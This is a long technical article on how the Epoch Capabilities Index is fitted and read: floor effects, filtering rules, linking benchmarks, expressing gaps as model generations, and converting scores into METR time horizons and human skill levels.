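| 2 | 25% | 169 |
| 3 | 12% | 167 |
| 4 or more | 6% | 165 or less |

Bad luck raises the estimate by 13 points, while similarly likely good luck lowers it by only a few. The estimate averages about 172.5 over all possible results, which is 2.5 points too high. If a zero counted as 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the average would be almost 5 points too high.

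The same lopsidedness makes weak models look weaker than they are, because an unlucky zero lowers their implied capability by more than a lucky answer raises it. In a joint fit, errors in capability and difficulty can also reinforce each other. Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty raises the estimated capability of a model that scores slightly better on it.

For a benchmark that no model can do, the Bayesian fit could err in the other direction. Suppose several models at 150 all score zero on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21. Because the fit treats each zero as 0.1%, it will place the difficulty between roughly 171 and 183, depending on how much noise it assigns to the benchmark. The estimate would be the same if the true difficulty were 250. Only scores from a model that solves some of the questions can correct it.

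### Filters and easier benchmarks

Epoch AI's main safeguard is to leave out models that have too few informative scores. According to its methodology page, a model gets a general ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 "after normalization". If a model qualifies, the fit includes all its scores, even those near the floor. For example, Epoch AI lists a score of 8% for GPT-5 nano on FrontierMath, which would not count towards the four but would stay in the fit.

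The 10% threshold is sensible because the methods differ much more at lower scores. The columns of the information table differ by a factor of about three at a score of 10% and more than 100 at 1%, so an index that relied on scores near 1% would depend heavily on the choice of method.

Epoch AI's FAQ has a looser rule, which requires at least four benchmark evaluations but sets no condition on the scores. A model with scores of 2%, 3%, 15% and 40% would meet this rule but not the one on the methodology page. For domain scores, the FAQ's rule is the stricter one. It requires a score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain, while Epoch AI's page on domain scores requires only two benchmarks.

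| Document | General ECI | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology page | 4 scores between 10% and 90% | No rule given |
| FAQ | 4 scores, no range | 2 scores between 5% and 95% |
| Page on domain scores | 4 benchmarks, no range | 2 benchmarks, no range |

The stricter rules probably apply, and the others are probably shortened or older descriptions. The difference matters for domain scores because Epoch AI still calculates them by least squares, with the difficulties and slopes held fixed. Two scores of 2% would give such a fit very little information about a model's capability.

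The methodology page does not define "normalization". If it means rescaling for chance, a normalized score of 10% equals a raw score of 32.5% on a four-option test and 55% on a two-option test. An early model's raw score of 30% on MMLU, a four-option test, would then not count towards the four results the model needs.

#### Why easier benchmarks help

Filtering keeps unreliable estimates out of the index by removing the affected models. Placing those models instead requires benchmarks on which they get middling scores. Epoch AI added older benchmarks for this reason, explaining that a wider range of difficulty makes its estimates more precise.

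A single benchmark can also cover more of the range if its questions vary in difficulty. But it then has few questions at each level, as *a benchmark is a sensor* explains for a test of 1,000 questions.

Spreading questions over a wider range of difficulties provides much more information on weak models, but less on models in the middle. Suppose all 1,000 questions have a slope of 1. If they all have a difficulty of 0, they provide about 11 units of information on a model at −4.5 and about 250 on a model at 0. If they are instead spread evenly over ten difficulties from −4.5 to 4.5, they provide about 62 units on the weak model, nearly six times as much, and about 99 on the model at 0, a 60% drop.

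For its time horizon metric, METR similarly included software tasks that take a person only seconds, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do almost none of the longer ones.

Epoch AI takes scores on older benchmarks from developers' own reports and acknowledges that developers may have picked the flattering ones. It limits this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but these probably help less with early models, for which a developer's report may be the only source.

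Old and new benchmarks may also measure somewhat different things. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) starts from Barry's Bayesian version but estimates four capabilities for each model instead of one. One of the four axes that emerged is "Legacy QA", separate from scientific knowledge, agentic work and fluid intelligence. If older question-and-answer tests form their own axis, an early model that did well on them may not have been equally capable on the other axes, but a single index has to treat them all as one capability.

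### Linking tests that are far apart

A mathematics test for 16-year-olds is almost useless for measuring the ability of 7-year-olds, who would get nearly everything wrong. School scales that cover many grades therefore usually link neighbouring grades in a chain rather than linking such distant ages directly.

Suppose only one test-taker has taken both an easy test and a hard test, each with 100 questions and a slope of 1. The standard error of the estimated distance between the tests depends on how close the test-taker's scores are to 0% or 100%.

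| Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test | Estimated distance | Standard error from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.9 | 0.65 |
| 98.5% | 1.5% | 8.4 | 1.2 |

Three links like the first one cover 8.3 units, nearly the same distance as the last link alone. The squares of independent standard errors add, so the chain's standard error is 0.35 × √3, or about 0.6, half that of the single long link. The chain uses three times as many results, and using three test-takers like the one in the last row would reduce the long link's error to almost the same value. But each of them would have a 39% chance of getting everything right on the easy test or nothing right on the hard one, and the link would then give no distance.

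Long links also depend more on assumptions about the shape of the curve, guessing and faulty questions. But a chain accumulates any bias its links share. If each grade's test tends to be placed slightly too far from the one before, a twelve-grade scale adds up eleven such errors.

An AI index needs overlap between the benchmarks used to test older and newer models. A model from 2020 and a model from 2026 may have no benchmark in common on which both have a middling score, so the estimated distance between them depends on models from the years in between that took both older and newer tests. Adaptive tests in schools avoid this problem by choosing questions close to each pupil's level. AI testers could do the same for any old model that still runs.

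### What happened when earlier models went back in

Ho and colleagues based their main results on data from 2023 onwards, because they had only a handful of models from between 2019 and 2023. They recognised that choosing a cut-off date adds a risk of overfitting, so they repeated the analysis with the roughly 100 earlier scores.

| | Data from 2023 onwards | With earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the best models' capability, in raw units per year | 0.55 | 0.42 |
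| 95% confidence interval | 0.45 to 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Estimated acceleration in 2024 | 1.95 times | About 1.7 times |
| Start of the acceleration | April | Middle of the year |

They call the findings similar overall, though the annual growth is almost a quarter lower. They warn that the earlier estimates are less reliable because the data are sparse. Sparse data is a different problem from floor effects. A model with only three scores, all middling, has sparse data but no floor effect, while a model with 20 scores of zero has a floor effect even though it has more data.

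Sparse data can make an estimate too high or too low. When Ho and colleagues required fewer benchmarks for each model, for example, more models came out with implausibly high or low capabilities. Each floor effect, however, biases estimates in one direction. Unlucky zeros make early models look too weak and so exaggerate later growth, while uncorrected guessing makes them look too strong and hides some of that growth.

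Slower growth in earlier years can explain most of the drop from 0.55 to 0.42 without either problem, because adding slow years lowers the average even if every model is placed correctly. In the main analysis, capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 afterwards. If the slower pace had also held from 2019, the average from then until autumn 2025 would be about 0.43 units a year.

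Measurement error alone could produce the drop only if the earliest models were placed almost 0.9 units too high, since a difference of 0.13 units a year adds up to that over nearly seven years. That is more than the gap between GPT-4 and o1. Uncorrected guessing might account for part of it, but probably not all.

The estimated acceleration is much more fragile. It is the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one, and the earlier pace depends heavily on the earliest models. Placing them a quarter of a unit too low would raise that pace from 0.35 to 0.40 and reduce the ratio from 1.95 to about 1.7. A single unlucky zero can misplace a model by a quarter of a unit if it has few other scores.

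Two further fits could separate the causes. Researchers could randomly delete recent models' scores until they are as sparse as those from 2020, then see how much the trend changes. They could also remove every score below 10% and fit the index again. In their robustness checks, Ho and colleagues vary the overlap between benchmarks, the anchor, the choice of benchmarks, the curve and the period, but not the treatment of low scores. Their simulations of a sudden acceleration don't address the problem either, because they keep only scores between about 5% and 95%.

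## Reading a gap in points as a generation of models

An ECI of 150 means little to anyone who has not worked with the scale. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest comparing gaps with the distance between two widely used models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Dividing a gap by that distance gives its size in generational jumps. They prefer models to benchmarks for this comparison because more people know models from their own work.

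### How large a jump is

In the paper's raw units, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high effort setting, is at 2.65. One jump is therefore 1.05 units, and a model's distance from GPT-4 is

jumps above GPT-4 = (C − 1.60) / 1.05

OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, scores 2.16 on its high setting. That is 0.56 units above GPT-4, or about half a jump.

The best models' capability grew by 0.55 units a year in the same data, so a jump of 1.05 units should take about 1.9 years, but GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. The two figures differ because 0.55 is the slope of a trend line, and a single model can be above or below the line. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 was 3 points above the trend for its release date, while GPT-5 was almost exactly on it.

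The simplest yardstick on the ECI is the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, because Epoch AI fixes both values. The September data put GPT-4 at 126.2, so the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 23.8 points, about a fifth larger. But GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the jump could be as small as 20 points or as large as 29.

A jump has no units, so jumps can be compared across versions of an index. The next table does this for six models, using the 2025 paper and the ECI of September 2026.

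| Model | Jumps above GPT-4, 2025 paper | Jumps above GPT-4, ECI of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| o1-mini | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| o1 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| o3 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The two columns never differ by more than a tenth of a jump, even though Epoch AI added many new models between the two versions. This suggests the fit is fairly stable for models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Small differences can still change the order, as with o1-mini and GPT-4.5, which swap places between the columns. Some agreement is expected, because the two versions use the same equation and share much of their data.

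### Whether GPT-5 was a bigger step than GPT-4

When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, they placed GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is therefore 0.99 units, about 1.6 times the 0.61 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They describe it as "possibly twice as large", which overstates the ratio. The larger step to GPT-5 is surprising because, as they acknowledge, many people found it less impressive than the step to GPT-4.

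#### Many releases in between

One possible reason is that there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In the same data, GPT-4o is at 1.76, o1 at 2.26 and o3 at 2.48. Someone who had tried each new model had seen 87% of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 before GPT-5 came out. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was only 0.13 units.

This explains the disappointment of people who had used o3, but not of those who went straight from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a step of 0.85 units. GPT-5's value of 2.61 is for its highest reasoning setting, which some of them may never have used. Among later models, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant at 143.6, 15 points lower. If GPT-5 lost as much when it answered without long reasoning, a GPT-4o user would have gained less than 6 points instead of almost 21.

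#### The uncertain position of GPT-3

Ho and colleagues' other reason is the sparse data on early models. They also use text-davinci-001 to represent GPT-3. This is a later version that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, so people who remember the original 2020 GPT-3 may be thinking of a weaker model.

The two steps would be equal if GPT-3 were at 0.63 instead of 1.01. Its estimate would then be off by 0.38 units, or about 9 ECI points. An error of nearly this size is plausible, because the 90% interval for Meta's LLaMA-65B, which has a similar capability, extends 8 points below its ECI score of 109.7. GPT-3's interval would probably be wider.

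An error in GPT-4's position matters twice as much as one in GPT-3's, because moving GPT-4 up lengthens the first step and shortens the second. If GPT-3 were 4 points too high and GPT-4 were 2.6 points too low, correcting both errors would make the steps equal.

Reversing the result would take much larger errors. For the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to be 1.6 times the later one, GPT-3 would have to be a whole unit (about 24 ECI points) lower. Given the measurement error, the two steps could have been about the same size, but the first is unlikely to have been much bigger.

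#### What users notice

People may also judge models by things the index leaves out, such as speed and price, which Ho and colleagues mention. If a developer makes a model ten times cheaper without changing its answers, its capability estimate stays the same, but many users would call the change a big improvement.

New uses could matter as well. Someone who needs help writing letters will notice the first model that writes a good one, but large gains in competition mathematics after that may make no difference to them. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and Ho and colleagues cite no survey of what users thought.

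The many releases probably explain most of the reaction to GPT-5, at least among people who followed the field closely. The ratio of 1.6 is weak evidence anyway, because a different link function could also change it. The GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump is a reasonable unit for models released since 2023, but it is of little use for judging GPT-3.

### Why product names are not units

Version numbers are an unreliable way to count generations. Each developer chooses its own, and the same change in a name can accompany very different changes in capability.

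| From | To | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 (June 2023) | −4.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4.5 | +11.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | +4.3 |
| o3 | GPT-5 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | +11.1 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano on the same day, but their scores differ by almost 10 points, nearly half of a 20-point jump. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, which is 20.6 points above GPT-5 nano, so models with "GPT-5" in their names span more than a whole jump. GPT-6 Astra has the next whole version number, but Lee gives it 166, only 4 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

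The choice of pair also changes how large a forecast sounds. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, which adds 1.65 units. They describe this gain as three times the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, or twice the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5. It is also 1.6 times the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Headlines could therefore report the same forecast as "three generations" or "one and a half generations", so a claim about generations needs to name both models in the pair.

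A jump between two named models also does not correspond to a fixed length of time. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart, about a year's progress on the trend, but OpenAI released them just over five months apart. GPT-4.5 was well below the trend for the best models when it came out, because it did not use the step-by-step reasoning that had raised o1's score.

### When two scores are comparable

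#### The same version of the same index

ECI scores, like Intelligence Index totals, should be compared only within one version. Lee's analysis puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, but Bogaart and colleagues put it at 169 in November 2026. The Bayesian method that Barry introduced may explain some of the increase, and new benchmark results the rest.

This affects comparisons with newer models. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 in Lee's analysis and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 in November, an apparent gain of 10 points, or half of a 20-point jump. If Fable 5.1's score also rose by 3 points between the two versions of the index, the real gain is 7 points.

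Indices with similar names can differ even more. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, few results connect the private and public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

#### A stated effort setting

A model's name doesn't show how long the model spent on each problem. The ECI once listed each setting separately, but Aigazine, a technology news site, reports that Epoch AI now uses each model's strongest result across all settings. An older Epoch AI table lists GPT-5 mini at 142.0 on its medium setting, while the September 2026 data list it at 145.9 with no setting given. The new rule probably explains part of the 3.9-point rise.

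Ranking models by their best results makes them easier to compare, but it hides what those results cost. On an earlier version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 65 on its "xhigh" setting, which cost $2.72 per task. The model's maximum setting cost $3.76. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at its own maximum setting for $2.34. Whether Fable 5.1's two-point lead is worth 16% more money depends on the user.

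#### A gap larger than the uncertainty

In September 2026, the top four models on the index were within 1.4 ECI points of each other: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each score had a 90% interval of about 3 points in either direction, so their order was uncertain.

With intervals of that width, a rough rule is that two models must be about 4 points apart (3 × √2) before there is a 95% chance that the higher one is really ahead. That gap is a fifth of a 20-point jump. The rule assumes that the models' errors are independent, which is not fully true, so Epoch AI's direct probabilities are better where they exist. Even if there is a 99% chance that one model is ahead, its lead could still be small.

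The same caution applied in 2025. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 raw units of each other, which is also roughly a fifth of a jump.

Some intervals are too lopsided for the rough rule. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8 in the September data, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. Its central value is 6 points below GPT-5's, but it could be nearly 8 points above.

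#### Scores well inside the benchmarks' range

Gaps are least reliable for models that fail or solve nearly everything, for the same reasons that early models are hard to place. The weakest model in Epoch AI's September table, a small version of StableLM from 2023, scores 54.3, with an interval from 32.6 to 71.8. That interval is almost two 20-point jumps wide, so a gap between this model and another weak one can't meaningfully be converted into a number of generations.

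The newest models have the opposite problem. They score close to 100% on many older benchmarks, which makes the unit least dependable for the models people most want to compare.

### The leading models of late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, holds the record at 174. It is 24 points above GPT-5, which is 23.8 points above GPT-4. By this measure, AI models advanced as far in the 15 months after GPT-5 as in the 29 months before it.

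| Model | Index data from | ECI | Points above GPT-5 | In 20-point jumps | In GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | September 2026 | 157.3 | 7.3 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 161.1 | 11.1 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 162.5 | 12.5 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 169 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 24 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

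These numbers are approximate. The size of the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump comes from the September data, while the two highest scores come from the Bayesian version. The uncertainty in GPT-4's score matters more than this mismatch. Fable 5.2 is 1.2 jumps above GPT-5 if the jump is 20 points, and 0.8 jumps above if it is 29 points.

The fixed 20-point unit avoids that problem and leaves only the uncertainty about the newer model. Claude Fable 5's interval, for example, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or 0.47 to 0.79 jumps above GPT-5. If Fable 5.2's interval were 3 points either way, the model would be 1.05 to 1.35 jumps above GPT-5. Its true interval could be wider, because the model is so far from the anchors.

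GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, is roughly level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI, so it is also more than one 20-point jump above GPT-5. But it did much worse than Fable 5.2 on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks Epoch AI's staff had needed to do. Judged against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and neither met the standard.

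Two models with nearly equal index scores can therefore differ greatly on a particular kind of work. The model with the higher score can also be the weaker one on that work, as GPT-6 Astra was in software engineering despite its narrow lead over Fable 5.1 on the index.

Ho and colleagues recognise a related weakness of the unit. Knowing that a future model is two jumps above today's best is not enough to predict which tasks it will be able to do. People who have used GPT-4 and GPT-5 have a sense of how big that past jump was, but not of what another jump of the same size would add.

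#### Points on a different scale

Readers can easily confuse points on different indices. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Those points were on Artificial Analysis's own index, not the ECI. Nine ECI points would be almost half of a 20-point jump, but dividing points from another index by 20 is meaningless.

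Because the Intelligence Index is a weighted average, a model can gain nine points by improving nine percentage points on every test, or 60 on one test with a weight of 15%. Score levels also differ between the indices, with GPT-6 Astra at 169 on the ECI but 57 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page.

Carbon's lead over Argon is easier to judge when compared with another gap on the same index. It was three quarters of the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on version 5.

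The Progress Index from Artificial Analysis is closer to the ECI because it also uses IRT, but its points have a different size. To compare the two, a reader could divide other gaps on the Progress Index by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The results would be in jumps, like the figures in the table above, and a large disagreement with those figures would suggest that the choice of benchmarks matters. The same calculation would probably fail on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, because GPT-4 would score close to zero on most of its tests.

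## Translating points into tasks, human time and human skill

A gap measured in jumps shows how far apart two models are, but not what the better one can do. Researchers have tried to show this by converting capability into benchmark scores, the time a task takes a person, and levels of human skill.

### Predicted scores on named benchmarks

The most direct way to convert points into task performance is to use the index's equation to predict benchmark scores. Epoch AI plots a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score for a model at any ECI. For example, a model at 160 should score about 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI. If its true ECI is 3 points lower, its expected WeirdML score is 72%, and if it is 3 points higher, 80%.

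The scatter of actual scores around the curve is a bigger source of error. When Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores, the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation (an R² of 0.71) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. If models' scores on a benchmark typically lie 25 percentage points from their average, the typical prediction error is about 13 points with an R² of 0.71 and about 11 points with 0.81. A prediction of 76% then makes an actual score of 40% unlikely, but is too imprecise to distinguish a score of 70% from one of 80%.

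These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the fit used the same scores to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. A stricter test would be to hide some of a model's scores, refit the index and predict the hidden ones.

Some errors follow a pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, the predictions were too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind does the reverse.

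Epoch AI's domain scores can correct for such strengths. A mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score of 170 is therefore a better starting point than its general score of 166 for predicting its result on a new mathematics benchmark.

### From capability to human working time

A percentage on WeirdML means little to someone who has never seen the benchmark. Hours of work are more familiar, which is why METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

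METR typically gets about four people to try each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. According to Fithian, it had to use an expert's value instead for 29% of the tasks.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

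#### The formula

Ho and colleagues took the AI models that had both a capability estimate and a METR horizon. They randomly chose about 60% of these models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and kept the other 40% to test it. The result, with the horizon in minutes and C in the paper's raw units, was

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The R² was 0.85. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which scores 1.60, and METR's estimate is about 4 minutes. It gives 3 hours for GPT-5, which scores 2.65, about a third longer than METR's estimate.

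The horizon doubles each time C rises by 0.19 raw units (ln 2 / 3.69). That is 4.5 or 5.5 ECI points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave the rule that one doubling matches about 5 points, which is halfway between those two values.

#### One straight line and one exponential

The formula contains an exponential, so equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by the same factor. The table starts from GPT-5 and applies the 5-point rule.

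| ECI | Horizon | Hours added by the last 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2.3 hours | |
| 155 | 4.6 hours | 2.3 |
| 160 | 9.1 hours | 4.6 |
| 165 | 18 hours | 9.1 |
| 170 | 37 hours | 18 |

If the best models gain points at a steady rate, the same progress appears as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as a sharply upward curve on a chart of the horizon in hours. At Ho and colleagues' trend of 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months.

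#### Whether the 5-point rule still holds

Epoch AI stated its rule only for the time of the launch, and both measures have changed since. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures allow several rough checks if a working week is counted as 40 hours.

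| Comparison | ECI points | Doublings of the horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 5.1 (4 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes) | 4.7 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 to 19 | 4.1 (2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours) | 3.9 to 4.6 |
| One year of Epoch AI's trend | 14 | 3.3 (one every 3.6 months) | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 24 | 4.2 (one every 3.6 months for 15 months) | 5.8 |

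The results range from about 4 to 6 points per doubling, so 5 is still a fair approximation. The checks are too rough to show a change in this rate. For example, if Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, the second row would give 5 to 6 points per doubling.

The rule is also an average over a long range. It works worst for models of GPT-4's era because many of them have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that a task's length hardly affects its difficulty for AI.

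#### How precise the hours are

Converting points into hours makes the result easier to understand but less certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers 3.6 doublings. That equals 18 ECI points, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The human times add another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between the people METR timed would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

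An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes only the formula's constant, −4.58. The 3.69, which determines how many points make a doubling, stays the same, so ratios between horizons are more reliable than the hours themselves.

The formula also predates several revisions. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). Epoch AI's later move to a Bayesian method also changed the capability estimates, though only slightly for most models. The formula remains usable, but a precise conversion would require refitting it.

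The conversion from capability scores to time horizons is least reliable for models much stronger than those it was fitted on. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they converted into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The unit needs care because the formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks counting all 24 hours of each day and 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. The longest tasks in the data Fithian analysed take people about 30 hours, and he points out that longer tasks need not follow the same line.

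### Why the agreement proves less than it seems

An R² of 0.85 between two measures that different organisations built separately is weaker confirmation of both than it looks, partly because few models had both measurements. Ho and colleagues had about two dozen such models, which left only about ten for the test.

Any two measures that rise over time will correlate. The logit of a model's score on GPQA Diamond, which involves no programming, predicted the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.75. Much of the agreement therefore arises because newer models are better at nearly everything.

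The combined index still did better than most single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for a comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon. This is odd for a coding benchmark, since METR's tasks are mostly software, and it shows that such small samples can't establish much.

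#### Similar tasks on both sides

METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Many of the ECI's benchmarks test coding and mathematics, which also have checkable answers. If developers improve their models mostly on such tasks, the two measures will rise together even if progress elsewhere is much slower.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024, based on the ECI, METR's horizon and two other measures. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify, and says it would like to include measures from outside programming and mathematics.

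Agreement between the two measures would be stronger evidence if they used different kinds of task. A useful test would compare the ECI with the time people take on tasks such as planning a research project or handling a dispute. But human time may be a poor measure for such tasks. Fithian cites two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, METR's own study of video-understanding tasks and a study of a broad range of economically relevant work.

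#### Two versions of the same calculation

The two measures also use the same logistic equation. Fithian fitted an IRT model to METR's results, which gives each AI model a capability score. After a simple rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. They matched METR's horizons better than Fithian's corrected horizons did.

METR's published horizons may therefore work more like an IRT capability score than a direct measurement of time. If so, the straight line that Ho and colleagues found shows that two IRT scores agree, not that each doubling of human time is an equal step in capability. Lewis's doubts about the ECI's distances would then apply to both scales.

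### Estimating human time from models' results

*BRIDGE*, which infers tasks' difficulty from AI models' results, relies on METR's data to convert it into human time. Its researchers fitted a straight line to 170 tasks of known length:

ln(human time) = slope × difficulty + constant

The line had an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task 3 units harder takes a person about 11.5 times as long. These units come from a separate fit, so they are not Ho and colleagues' raw units.

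The method works better for whole benchmarks than for single tasks. If the tasks' lengths typically vary by a factor of 10 around their average, an R² of 0.81 means that the estimate for one task is typically off by a factor of 2.7. A task estimated at one hour could easily take a person 20 minutes or three hours. Across hundreds of tasks, many of these errors cancel out.

The researchers then applied the line to four other benchmarks:

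- SWE-bench Verified, with its software faults
- MLE-bench, which consists of machine-learning competitions
- GDPval, which has work tasks from 44 occupations
- Cybench, with its cybersecurity challenges

SWE-bench Verified has human judgements to compare the estimates with, and the two agreed well. But those judgements were only broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to 1 hour, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three and still fall in the right range.

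*BRIDGE* puts the doubling time of the horizon at about six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven. The two estimates are not fully independent, because *BRIDGE* uses METR's human times to convert its scale into hours. The method also can't place a task on the scale if no model solves it, so the researchers left out every Cybench task that all the models failed.

### Hours on a benchmark and hours at work

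METR compares its times to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, and its tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, so a 40-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace a person for a week. In follow-up work, METR found that models did much worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automatic checks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about their models' work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

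Naam concludes that forecasts based on the horizon are badly misleading. His comparison is good evidence against reading the horizon to mean that a model can do any job of that length. It is weaker evidence on whether the ECI predicts METR's horizon, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 or 41 is well within that range.

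An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. Suppose 15% of a company's requests are impossible for the model because they are unclear or need access it doesn't have. To reach 80% overall, the model must then succeed on 94% of the others, which it can do only if they are much shorter. If more than 20% are impossible, no task length gives an 80% success rate.

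### Placing people on the scale

Researchers can treat people as if they were AI models and estimate their capability from their benchmark scores, instead of converting capability into human time. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did this in 2026 with human results from earlier studies, using Ho and colleagues' method. Its data include committees, which are panels whose members' answers count together.

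| Group | Estimated capability | Scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH Level 5 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | GPQA Diamond 69.7% and 81.2%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
| Top performer | 4.53 | GeoBench 90%, MATH Level 5 90% |

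On this scale, domain experts are level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose March 2025 version has an ECI of 144.6. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the same scale as the experts, above them but below a committee. The researchers concluded that the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

#### Fourteen scores

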